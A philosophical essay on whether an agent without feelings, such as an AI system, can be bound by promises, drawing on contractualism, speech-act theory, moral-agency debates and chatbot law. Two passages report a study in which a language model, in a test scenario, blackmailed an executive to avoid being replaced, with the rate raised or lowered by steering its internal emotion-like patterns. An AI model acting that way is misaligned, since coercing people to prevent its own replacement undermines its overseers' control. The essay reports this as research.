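# Can an agent without feelings be bound by promises? Contractualist and instrumental accounts

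## What a promise is, and what it means to lack feelings

A promise is an undertaking that one party, the promisor, gives to another, the promisee, to do or not do something. Almost everyone agrees that people ought to keep their promises, but philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about why. The question matters beyond ethics because trade, contract law and (in the social contract tradition) political authority all depend on agreements. The usual promisor is a person who would feel bad about letting the promisee down. AI systems can now also write "I will do it by tomorrow", and nobody knows whether they feel anything. Whether a promise can bind an agent without feelings depends a good deal on what "bind" means and which feelings the agent lacks.

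### What is peculiar about promissory obligation

People take on promissory duties by choice and owe them only to the promisee, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out. Most other moral duties, such as the duty not to injure others, apply whether or not people choose them, and are owed to everyone.

A duty to a particular party in this sense is a directed obligation, and it gives that party a standing that bystanders lack. According to Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, the promisee may fittingly demand performance and blame the promisor after a breach, and only the promisee can forgive the breach. On the traditional view, which goes back at least to Grotius, only the promisee can release the promisor from the duty. Molina argues that some undertakings can also be cancelled by the person who gives them, with sexual fidelity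 between partners as the main example, and calls these commitments rather than promises. So a machine that said "I will pay you, unless I decide otherwise and tell you so" might have taken on something, but on the traditional view it would not have promised.

A promisor also seems to create a duty just by undertaking it. A person who deliberately smashes a neighbour's window acquires a duty through a deliberate act too, but the damage creates that duty. David Hume found the promisor's way of creating a duty so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation, the doctrine that a priest's words turn bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ.

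The "seems" is important, because philosophers dispute whether anyone has such a power. Joseph Raz held that promises bind, whether or not a society has rules about promising, because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, objects that a power does not exist merely because it would be good to have it. A dean can suspend students if the conduct rules give the dean that power, even if a faculty committee would use it better. Murphy agrees with Hume that promises bind because of the social value of the practice of promising, but acknowledges that on this view the promisor no longer really owes the duty to the promisee. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes the alternative, on which breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Murphy's objection to Raz looks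 right, but the Humean view has a serious weakness. An unpaid seller has a complaint that the rest of the town does not have, and a theory of promising ought to account for it.

### A sale on credit

Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, describes a buyer who wants a $100 painting but has no cash. The seller leaves tomorrow for a remote place, and the two will probably never meet again. The buyer promises to transfer the money tomorrow if the seller hands over the painting now.

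In this version of the example, the buyer is a machine and the numbers are different. The goods are worth 100 to the machine and cost the seller 40. The machine takes them today and promises to pay 60 tomorrow, when the seller can no longer reach it.

| | Machine buyer gains | Seller gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer keeps the promise | 40 | 20 |
| Buyer breaks the promise | 100 | −40 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 |

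The sale creates 60 of value whether or not the machine pays, because goods that cost the seller 40 are worth 100 to the machine. Payment only determines how that value is divided. Once the machine has the goods, paying makes it 60 worse off. But a seller who expects the machine not to pay will not sell, and then both get nothing, when the machine could have gained 40 and the seller 20.

The seller needs assurance, meaning justified confidence that the buyer will pay. Given the payoffs, if the chance of payment is p, the sale is worth 20p − 40(1 − p) to the seller on average, which is above zero only when p is more than two-thirds. It is therefore not enough for the machine to be only slightly more likely than not to keep its promise.

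### What "bound" can mean

Someone who says that the machine is bound to pay could mean any of these:

- The machine owes the 60. The obligation applies to it, whether or not it cares.
- The machine has a reason of its own to pay, one that its own aims supply.
- The machine is accountable. If it does not pay, the seller may justifiably blame it or demand an answer.
- The machine will in fact pay.

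With an ordinary honest adult, the answers usually agree, which is why one word is enough for all four. In other cases they differ. A swindler who never meant to pay still owes the money. A debtor in a coma owes it too, but nobody may blame him for missing the date. A vending machine will almost certainly drop the can, but it owes the customer nothing, though the company that runs it may. A buyer who is afraid of the police has a reason to pay, and he would still have that reason if he discovered that the debt was a clerical error.

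Some older theories already separate these questions. Thomas Hobbes thought that a promisor transfers a right to the promisee by an act of will, but that words alone are too weak to hold anyone, and that such bonds get their strength "from Feare of some evill consequence upon the rupture". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him as giving one account of what a promise is and another of what gives it force. Raz, by contrast, ties obligation closely to reason. On his account, a promise gives the promisor a reason to do the promised act and a further reason to disregard most of the considerations against doing it. If that is correct, a machine that owes the 60 also has a reason to pay it, but its goals may still not lead it to pay.

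### Contractualism, contractarianism and instrumental rationality

Instrumental rationality is choosing whatever best serves one's existing aims, given one's beliefs. Verbeek notes that it is the dominant conception of practical rationality in economics. In its standard form, an agent considers only the options still open and their consequences. So when tomorrow arrives, the buyer has no reason to pay, because it already has the painting and paying cannot get it anything more. Verbeek is not satisfied with this result, because sensible people keep promises of this kind and it seems odd to call them all irrational, especially when a buyer known to reason in the standard way could never have got the painting.

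Contractarianism derives morality from instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces the view to Hobbes and names David Gauthier as its leading modern exponent. Moral constraints are those that self-interested agents benefit from agreeing to and keeping, even if they don't care about each other. Getting them to comply is harder than getting them to agree, because everyone gains from cooperation but each would do best by cheating while the others kept their word. Gauthier's answer, roughly, is that agents benefit from being the kind who keep agreements with others of the same kind.

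Contractualism is a different theory, despite its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* uses the word for T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. We test a principle by comparing individuals' objections to it. I cannot reasonably reject a principle that burdens me if every alternative would burden someone else more heavily. Scanlon applies this test to promises through a principle about giving others assurance.

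Contractarianism and contractualism both allow for agents who want to justify themselves to others. Contractarians treat this wish as strategic, because justifying myself helps get other people to do what serves my interests. According to contractualists, a moral agent wants to do it for its own sake.

In the sale, a contractualist would ask whether the seller could reasonably reject a principle that allowed buyers to keep both the goods and the money. A contractarian would ask whether the machine does better, by its own standards, as the sort of agent that pays. Neither theory's definition mentions a feeling, though an "intrinsic desire" to justify oneself comes close. Whether an agent could have that desire without feeling anything depends on exactly what it lacks.

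### Four ways to be without feelings

An agent might lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be that agent. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that resembles a human as closely as possible but has no consciousness. A zombie buyer could say the words of a promise, take the goods and pay on time without experiencing any of it.

An agent might instead be conscious but never feel pleasure or pain. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls such beings philosophical Vulcans, after the *Star Trek* species. They see, think and act, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. On some theories of desire, they could not want anything, because wanting something involves pleasure at getting it or at the prospect of getting it. Kant, too, suggested in his lectures that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would understand everything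 but not be moved by any of it. Chalmers disagrees, because a philosophical Vulcan could judge that science is important and act to advance it, which looks like having a goal. He also points to neuroscientists who distinguish "wanting" from "liking", and who argue that separate systems produce them and that each can occur without the other. Their evidence comes from creatures that have both systems, so it does not directly show that a creature that never had any capacity for liking could want things. In the sale example, though, the machine needs no aims beyond ranking 100 above 40 and 40 above 0, and acting on that ranking.

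Lacking moral emotions, such as guilt, shame, resentment, sympathy and similar feelings about right and wrong, is a narrower condition. Someone could enjoy food and dread the dentist but feel no guilt about an unpaid debt. Guilt is the moral emotion most relevant to promising. Molina treats it as a fitting response in a person who has broken an undertaking, and Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, list it among the emotions that push people to act, in this case to repair the harm. An agent without guilt might still owe the 60, but it would lack one familiar source of pressure to pay.

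The remaining possibility is an agent with states that work like emotions but that it may not feel. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares this to a laptop's memory, which stores and retrieves information without anyone supposing that the laptop experiences remembering. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes emotion-like states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. The researchers took 171 emotion words, had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded the accompanying patterns of internal activity. They then artificially strengthened or weakened some of these patterns. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, an early version did so 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern while suppressing "calm" raised the rate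 to 72%, and doing the reverse lowered it to zero. Anthropic calls such states functional emotions and does not claim that the model feels them.

Goldenberg and Gross think that even "functional" is too generous. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts through an episode. They do not require conscious feeling or a body, but they see no such reorganization in the model, only representations that shift what it writes, as any other feature of the context would. The steering results do show that the patterns influence conduct, which may be what matters to a seller who just wants to get paid. A more direct problem for promising is that Anthropic found the patterns to be mostly local. They track the emotion relevant to the text at hand and do not persistently record how the model itself is doing. A promise made today and due tomorrow would seem to need something that lasts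 until then, or that reliably comes back when payment is due.

These conditions can overlap. A zombie might have functional emotions, for instance, and a being with a rich conscious life might have no guilt.

Researchers have not settled which of them fits present AI systems. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, tried to weigh the evidence on consciousness without relying on one theory. They used 13 perspectives on what consciousness is and 206 observable indicators, asked experts which indicators a given system had, and combined the results, giving more weight to perspectives that other experts found more plausible. Overall, the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and under some of the perspectives it favoured consciousness. The evidence against consciousness was much stronger for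 ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Surveys point the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 poll in which 3.39% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The figures for 2020 and 2024 concern systems that are now old. Expert opinion about both present and future systems also rests on theories of consciousness, many of which are incompatible with each other, as *AI and Consciousness* (2026) stresses. In December 2026, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming called both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" dubious (Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*).

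Pleasure and pain may be easier to investigate than consciousness. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes asking whether anything is good or bad for a system instead of whether it is conscious. The two questions could have different answers. Chalmers thinks there is a serious possibility that AI systems will become conscious before they can feel pleasure or pain, because engineers have standard ways to build analogues of perception and thought but no agreed way to build affect. A machine buyer that was conscious but could not feel pleasure or pain would be a philosophical Vulcan.

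## When a machine's words count as a promise

A speech act is something people do by speaking or writing, such as ordering, apologising or promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep has not promised anything. The machine buyer in the sale writes "I will pay you 60 tomorrow". Before asking whether it owes the money, we need to know whether it made a promise or, like the sleeper, only produced the words.

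### Searle's conditions

Discussions usually start from the philosopher John Searle's analysis of promising, published in the 1960s. The course summary *What is a Speech Act by John Searle* lists nine conditions for a sincere promise. The table merges the two that concern what the words express.

| Condition | What the speaker needs |
| --- | --- |
| Speaker and hearer share a language, are conscious and are not under duress | Knowledge of the language, consciousness |
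| The words express a future act of the speaker's | An idea of itself and of the act |
| The hearer would prefer the act done, and the speaker believes this | A belief |
| It is not obvious to both that the speaker will do the act anyway | No shared belief that the act is coming anyway |
| The speaker intends to do the act | An intention |
| The speaker intends the words to create an obligation to do it | An intention, and an idea of obligation |
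| The speaker intends the hearer to believe that both these intentions are present, by recognising what the speaker is trying to convey | An intention about the hearer's beliefs |
| The rules of the language make these words the right ones | Nothing further |

No condition asks the speaker to feel anything about the act or the hearer. A preference does appear, but it is the hearer's. The seller has to want the 60, and the machine only has to believe that the seller wants it. (This condition separates promises from threats. "I promise to smash your windows" is not a promise, because the hearer would rather keep the windows.)

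Searle presumably used the word "conscious" to exclude sleepers and people under anaesthetic. In humans, being awake and knowing what one is doing goes together with phenomenal consciousness, so he had little reason to separate them. A zombie would have the first without the second. If the condition is meant to ensure that both parties can take part in the exchange, a zombie seems to meet it, since it can follow a conversation and answer sensibly.

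Searle includes the ability to do the promised act under the intention condition rather than listing it separately, because someone who knows that he cannot do something can hardly intend to do it. Someone who wrongly thinks he can do it may promise sincerely and then fail. Chatbots sometimes promise things they have no means of doing, and whether such a promise is sincere would depend on what the chatbot represents about its own abilities.

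According to Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, a promise expresses an intention, but some other speech acts express feelings, such as regret in an apology or pleasure in congratulations. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, also count expressing remorse as one function of an apology. A machine without feelings might therefore be able to promise sincerely to pay, but not to apologise sincerely for paying late. But Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also doubt that chatbots are the right kind of linguistic or moral agents to apologise, and that doubt would extend to promises.

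Searle wanted to count insincere promises as promises. For these cases, he did not require the speaker to intend to do the act, only to intend that the utterance make him responsible for intending to do it. A swindler who takes the goods and never means to pay can meet this condition. Searle says that people who promise express an intention even if they do not have it, which is why "I promise to pay, but I don't intend to" sounds odd.

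The swindler's case gives only limited support to the idea that a machine can promise. The swindler lacks one intention but has the others, since he wants the seller to take him as committed and uses the words that do it. A machine with no intentions at all would be more like the sleeper than like an insincere promisor. Searle's *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969) allows that a speaker can sometimes fail to meet a condition and still perform the act, but it does not follow that a speaker with none of the intentions can make a promise.

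### A promise as an expression of resolve

Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, bases promissory obligation on what a promise expresses. In her view, a promise expresses resolve, and a speaker who publicly expresses resolve has to act as a resolved person would, whether or not they are actually resolved.

She reaches this conclusion by considering promises that are hard to explain on other theories. If promises bind because breaking them ruins one's reputation, a conman who borrows money in a remote town and disappears owes the locals nothing. If they bind because they raise expectations, a notoriously unreliable friend doesn't have to repay a loan, since nobody expected him to. But both conveyed that they were resolved to pay.

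Liberman uses "resolve" to mean an intention that resists revision. An ordinary intention is too weak for a promise, so someone who tells a friend that he plans to see her band tonight, unless a better offer comes up, has not promised to come. The resolve that a promisor expresses is also conditional on the promisee's acceptance, which Liberman uses to explain why the promisor owes the duty to the promisee in particular. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he has resolved to mow the neighbour's lawn, but only for as long as the neighbour accepts the plan. If the man later drops the plan, the neighbour has grounds to resent it even if he was warned, but a landscaper who overheard the announcement and got the same warning does not.

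The crucial step for machines is from expressing resolve to being bound by it. Liberman argues for this step mainly on the grounds of fairness to hearers, since people cannot read minds and need to be able to take each other's words at face value. She adds that other speech acts work the same way. For example, a student who, only to protect his grade, apologises for using his phone in class has still committed himself to not doing it again.

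Liberman acknowledges that she cannot fully defend this step and that the duty it gives is weak. Her example is a promise, made to a stranger on a delayed plane, to write a bad review of the airline. The stranger will never check and the review would make no difference to anyone, but a promisor who doesn't write it still does something slightly wrong. In the sale, the seller would also be 40 worse off, so other theories of promising can add to the duty.

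Liberman does not discuss speakers that could never be resolved about anything. Her fairness argument seems to cover them, because the seller can tell what is going on inside the machine no better than inside a swindler. But fairness to hearers would by itself also bind a doll with a voice chip that says "I promise to be your friend forever", and the doll owes the child nothing, however much the child relies on it.

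The rest of her theory explains why. She argues that dropping a resolution for no good reason is irrational because it undermines one's own long-term goals, and the doll has no goals or plans to undermine. Liberman also thinks that a promisor must recognise that she is making a promise, which the doll cannot do.

A harder case is a buyer that reasons in the standard instrumental way and drops every plan as soon as a better option appears. This buyer can never resolve to do anything, since a resolution would stop it from switching. Yet it makes plans, it knows what the seller will take its words to mean, and nothing prevents it from transferring the 60. Liberman's reasons for holding the swindler to his word seem to apply to this buyer too. If so, her theory requires an agent to make plans and understand promising, but not to have ever resolved to do anything.

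The notion of resolve could still make feeling a requirement for promising. In earlier work Liberman analysed a resolution as an intention plus a desire not to reconsider it, and on some theories of desire a being that cannot feel pleasure has no desires. But she says her theory of promising does not depend on this analysis, and she mentions Richard Holton's rival account, which replaces the desire with a second intention.

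### A promise with nobody to owe it

If a machine's words do create an obligation, someone has to bear it. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that with chatbots there is often nobody who can. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event, but there is no suitable candidate because nobody controlled or could foresee what a system did. The usual examples are self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Löhr thinks a chatbot's broken promise differs because the complaint belongs to one particular person, who has nobody to address it to.

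Löhr's main example is an imagined home assistant, Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning after the customer has bought it. It promises to buy its user a new product as soon as the product comes out, but fails to. Amazon cannot explain why. Its technicians can check whether the program works properly, and it does, because making mistakes is part of how the device learns. According to Löhr, the user therefore has no complaint against Amazon, and the device does not seem able to answer one.

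He thinks this leaves two options. People can broaden the notion of responsibility so that some chatbots can bear it, or they can accept that chatbots do not really speak, in which case, he argues, nobody has the words to describe what they are doing. He finds the first option more attractive.

Defenders of the proxy view would reject this choice because they hold that a person or company speaks through the chatbot. Philip Nickel, who first proposed the idea in 2013, compared the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The girl says the words, but the request is her father's. Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise. Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple cases. If a user orders chocolate through Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he rejects the view for an assistant that learns, because Amazon neither controls nor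 foresees most of what the assistant says.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, add two objections to the proxy view, although they write about assertion, not promises. First, it is usually unclear whose statements a general-purpose chatbot is supposed to be passing on. It is clearer when, say, a police department uses a system to issue traffic fines and stands behind all of them. Second, a proxy either just transmits a message, like someone reading from a script, or has some freedom in speaking for another person. Chatbots seem to do more than transmit, but a proxy with freedom needs the understanding and attitudes that the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

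Löhr's argument from control seems weaker for promises than for accidents. People regularly still owe what they promised when something goes wrong that they could neither control nor foresee. A shop whose courier loses a parcel, for example, still owes the customer the goods. So a company that lets a chatbot make promises to customers could owe what the chatbot promises in the course of business, even if no engineer could have predicted what it would say.

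The remaining promises have little to do with the company's business, such as the assistant's promise to be more careful about time zones in future. A defender of the proxy view can say that nobody owes anything under these promises. Nickel allows for this when he says that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies "or with nobody at all". Löhr would reply that there was then no promise, although people cannot help describing the exchange as one. That is true, but people also say that a vending machine refuses their coins without concluding that it is stubborn.

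### Whether chatbots speak at all

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) defends the option that Löhr finds less attractive. He argues that language models cannot perform any speech acts, including promises, because they lack a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and to predict and explain behaviour on that basis. He takes no stand on whether models are conscious or can form intentions.

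Tiehen starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn causes from correlations alone. In church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, the daily chance of rain was 71% higher when the church there had held prayers for rain within the past month. The economists who studied the records do not think the prayers caused the rain. Droughts made people pray, and in that region droughts also tended to end in rain. Someone who knew only the correlation could not tell these explanations apart.

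Searle's analysis requires a speaker who makes a promise to intend the hearer to recognise the speaker's intentions. Tiehen holds that language models can never do this, because they learn statistical patterns in text and do not understand causes. On the psychological theory he adopts, beliefs and desires are hidden causes of behaviour, so such a model cannot understand beliefs and therefore cannot intend a hearer to recognise its intentions.

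One objection is that models do well on tests of theory of mind. In one study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions with six layers of mental states (of the form "I know that you believe that I want…"), while humans answered 82% correctly. Tiehen replies that a model can do this by learning which words tend to accompany "belief" or "want". He says he would find it far more compelling than test scores if models put an understanding of minds to use, such as by regularly lying to people or threatening blackmail to achieve their goals.

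Anthropic's blackmail test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is at least some evidence of this kind. The situation was artificial, but the model's threats served a goal and could work only because of what the executive feared. Tiehen also acknowledges that researchers dispute Pearl's claim about deep learning. One reason to doubt the claim is that a lot of text reports what happened when people intervened in something, so a model trained on it learns from more than passive observation. Models that act as agents can also observe the results of their actions.

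Tiehen concedes that his argument may fail if an utterance counts as a speech act because of the mental state it expresses rather than the effect the speaker intends it to have. Liberman's account of promising is of the first kind. But she also requires promisors to recognise what they are doing, and because a promise needs someone to accept it, they may still need some understanding of the hearer.

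Williams and Bayne doubt that the question has a yes-or-no answer. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today is doing something close to asserting that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too. They cite experiments in which researchers found patterns in models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. The researchers could make a model treat false statements as true by shifting this activity, so the patterns work somewhat like beliefs.

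For promising, states that work like intentions matter more. Searle illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he takes. If the detective writes "bacon" and the man took pork chops, the detective can correct the list. The shopper can't fix his mistake that way, because his purchases were supposed to match his list. A promise is like the shopper's list. Williams and Bayne do mention internal states that set a model's task, such as translating a text or finding an antonym, and that researchers can use to start or interrupt the task. These states guide what the model is doing now, but an intention to pay tomorrow would have to guide its later actions.

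Feeling might matter to whether a machine can be sanctioned for what it says. Williams and Bayne report the view that speakers can make assertions only if others can sanction them, which requires that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints would not qualify, since nothing is bad for a thermometer. Defenders of this view suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it. If the same holds for promises, a machine that cared about being able to buy again might be able to make them without being conscious, provided that ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking counts as caring.

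Williams and Bayne also quote two philosophers who doubt that anything can be a speech act "in part, or to some degree", and their first example is the act of promising. The seller might agree, since a buyer that half-promised to pay 60 would not owe 30. But the capacity to promise can come in degrees. Parents hold a six-year-old to her promise to tidy her room, though no bank would accept her promise to repay a loan. Similarly, a machine might be able to make promises only about simple matters that it understands well.

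### Who is bound in law

The law can determine who has to pay without settling whether a machine can make a promise, because it does not need the machine to be the promisor. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The act's official comment treats such a program as a tool with no will of its own, and the person who uses it as generally responsible for the results.

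The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 for states to enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them. But the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Being unable to foresee what the machine would do, which matters so much in Löhr's argument, therefore does not by itself free the user.

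*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling about a chatbot's statements to a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket, even after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, called this argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

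The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation rather than a broken promise. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay, as the proxy view would suggest, but only for giving wrong information. The decision does not bind other courts.

In the sale, rules like these would make the person or company that used the machine to buy the goods liable for the 60. They help little if the seller cannot find that user or if nobody controls the machine. Some proposals would let AI systems make contracts in their own name, which would at least give the seller a legal claim against the machine. Whether the machine would also owe the money morally depends on whether something that may not be conscious can have moral obligations.

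## Whether owing something requires feeling anything

The law can hold whoever was using the machine liable for the 60, but it is harder to say whether the machine itself owes the money. Thermostats owe nothing, and the usual explanation is that they are not moral agents. Many philosophers would say the same of any machine without feelings, and *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) argues for this view in some detail.

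### Véliz on moral zombies

A moral zombie acts as people do wherever morality is concerned. It gives to charity, stands up for the weak and sometimes betrays its friends, but it never feels pain, pleasure, guilt or anything else. Véliz thinks we can conceive of such a creature but not of its being a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in the ways that matter. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

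1. A moral agent is autonomous and accountable.
2. Autonomy, in the sense that matters for morality, means governing oneself in response to reasons. Accountability means answering to others for how one treats their claims.
3. Nobody can do either without moral understanding.
4. Moral understanding requires having felt pleasure and pain.
5. Zombies and algorithms have felt neither, so they are not moral agents.

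She bases her account of autonomy on a review of eight things philosophers have meant by the word. She quickly rules out most of them. Acting without outside help, for instance, is too broad, because even tornadoes do it. She thinks algorithms lack autonomy in the remaining senses because people can only programme them, not persuade them with good reasons. That contrast is dated, because she had in mind systems that select job candidates or estimate who will commit a crime, and a user can now talk a language model out of a plan by explaining what is wrong with it. The model may merely react to the explanation as it would to any other text, but someone would have to show that. A zombie, which by definition behaves as we do, would also be as open to persuasion as anyone.

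Véliz responds to the difficulty about zombies by arguing that a zombie's goals are not really its own, because nothing moves it. Her argument draws on Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate anyone without some passion. She concludes that an entity that does not feel cannot value anything, and that an AI's "values" would at most be weighted items on a list.

Chalmers's philosophical Vulcans, who pursue science without enjoying it, are a counterexample if they are possible. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, also discusses angels imagined by the philosopher David DeGrazia, who feel nothing and aim to do certain things simply because they are right. DeGrazia doubts that the angels have anything at stake, since they do not care emotionally whether they succeed. Shepherd finds this somewhat compelling but notes that we readily talk about desires that are not conscious.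 Both philosophers are asking whether such beings have interests that others must respect. With a debt, the creditor is the one who needs to have something at stake, and an angel with nothing to lose could still borrow 60 from a creditor who had something to lose.

Véliz points out that people wronged by an algorithm seek redress from those who designed or supervised it. In her view, locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, since nobody can punish a thing that feels and values nothing. She also worries that blaming machines would let the people behind them escape responsibility. This is a good reason to keep companies liable, but a weaker reason to deny that the machine owes anything, because two parties can owe the same debt, as when a father guarantees his son's loan.

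Véliz's argument depends mostly on the claim that moral understanding requires having felt pleasure and pain. She does not require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour if they know what pain is like. But suppose a person asks a zombie that has never felt pain to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to that reason when it moves.

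When the example is a debt instead of a foot, the seller asks for the 60 "because you promised". This reason is a fact about an exchange the machine took part in. The machine does not need to imagine a sensation to know that it took the goods, that it got them by saying it would pay, and that the seller is 40 down until it does. Promisees need not even be able to suffer. People owe money to banks, tax offices and the estates of the dead, and defaulting on a bank loan is not a failure of empathy.

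Véliz could reply that promises ultimately matter because creatures who can be disappointed or ruined rely on them. A promisor with no idea what ruin is like would then be working from a rule book. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, illustrates what that might be like by imagining someone who cannot see what a painting depicts but works it out from a manual that lists the shapes of trees and fruit bowls as coordinates. He would get simple pictures right without ever seeing one as a picture. Denham is defending the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's view that people discern what morality requires by attending lovingly to others, and that rules are a poor substitute. Yet Murdoch gave rules some place, as in knowing why and when to pay the bills.

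Even the duty to return what one owes has exceptions. In Plato's *Republic*, a man has borrowed weapons from a friend who later goes mad and asks for them back, and everyone agrees that he should not return them. Véliz argues that no list of exceptions will ever be complete. A programmer who tells a machine not to make people cry, for example, will have to add an exception for vaccinating children. This is an objection to machines that follow lists. It applies to unfeeling machines in general only if recognising exceptions without a list requires feeling.

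### What Kant wanted moral feeling for

Immanuel Kant offers some support for Véliz's view, even though he based morality on reason and denied that any moral principle rests on feeling. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he wrote that a human being with no receptivity to moral feeling would be morally dead. By moral feeling he meant the capacity to take pleasure or displeasure in the thought that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. He added that nobody can have a duty to acquire this capacity, because human beings must already have it to be put under any obligation.

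Taken by itself, that would settle the matter against the machine. What Kant thought the feeling was for makes it less clear. It does not tell people what is right, and it does not make anything right. Its job is to give the thought of duty a hold on creatures who also want other things. Goy, in *Respect*, stresses that Kant considered the feeling of respect for the moral law indispensable, but also that he tied it to finite rational beings. God, he thought, feels no respect for the law, having no inclinations that could get in its way. God has no duties either, since a perfect will already wants whatever the law requires. (The young Kant may have given feeling a larger part. *Kant on Moral Sensibility & Moral Motivation* discusses an unpublished note from the 1760s in which the rules of morality "proceed from" a special feeling, and finds even that note unclear.)

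The machine buyer is neither human nor divine. It has no inclinations in Kant's sense, but it ranks 100 above 40, and this ranking plays the role that temptation plays in people. A mechanism without feeling might serve in place of moral feeling if moral feeling matters because something has to weigh duty against temptation, but not if the pleasure and displeasure matter in themselves. Kant seems not to have considered a being that has no feelings but can still act wrongly. His remark in the lectures that nothing would move rational beings without pleasure or displeasure suggests that feeling itself is necessary.

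### Semler's four capacities

The most systematic reply to Véliz is Jen Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). Semler asks us to imagine building a robot that is a moral agent when we can give it anything except consciousness. She argues that the robot could have each of four capacities that moral agency seems to require: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

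On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these needs to involve any feeling. It doesn't feel like anything to believe that Switzerland is a country. A lecturer can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any sensation of wanting it, and to intend something is largely to have a plan. The machine buyer would need to believe that payment is due and have a plan for making it. The argument is weakest for desire, because the lecturer wants the marker for the sake of something further, and Semler grants that this chain may end in a feeling of fulfilment, though she doubts that the feeling is part of the desire. Her examples also all involve conscious people who happen to feel nothing at that moment, so they leave open whether a creature that never felt anything could want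 a marker or a painting.

In Semler's sense, having a moral concept roughly means being able to use it correctly, including in new combinations. A machine that can think that the buyer owes the seller should also be able to think that the seller owes the buyer. Promising is one of the concepts she mentions. Feeling committed, or having had someone break a promise to you, may enrich that concept, but you can have it without either, just as you can know what sandpaper is without having touched any.

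The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees about the concept of moral wrongness, comparing an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman whose device tells her the colour of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the inferences that sighted people draw, but she does not grasp why certain colours make people calm or happy. Semler replies that the woman could learn this too, and that denying her the concept of red would be far too strict. This reply seems stronger for promises than for colours, because nothing about owing 60 corresponds to the look of red. A better objection is that correct use may not be enough, since a system might use "owe" correctly just by imitating people who understand it.

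Responding to moral reasons involves noticing morally relevant facts, counting them for or against an action, and being able to act differently had the facts been different. This gives a fairly concrete test for promises. If the seller says "forget about the money", the machine should recognize that it no longer has to pay. If the painting turns out to be a forgery, it should recognize that it may have grounds to withhold the 60. If it has merely found a better use for the money, it should still pay. Véliz objects that an agent must feel the pull of a reason to change course because of it. Semler replies that people often decide well without feeling any such pull, and sometimes decide well against it.

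Semler is less convincing about where the motive would come from. Her unconscious agent helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. The buyer in the sale has no such desire. Semler acknowledges that something would have to replace the motivation that people get from feelings. An agent that gets no pleasure from satisfying its own desires might, as she points out, have more desires about others than about itself, but nothing guarantees that it would.

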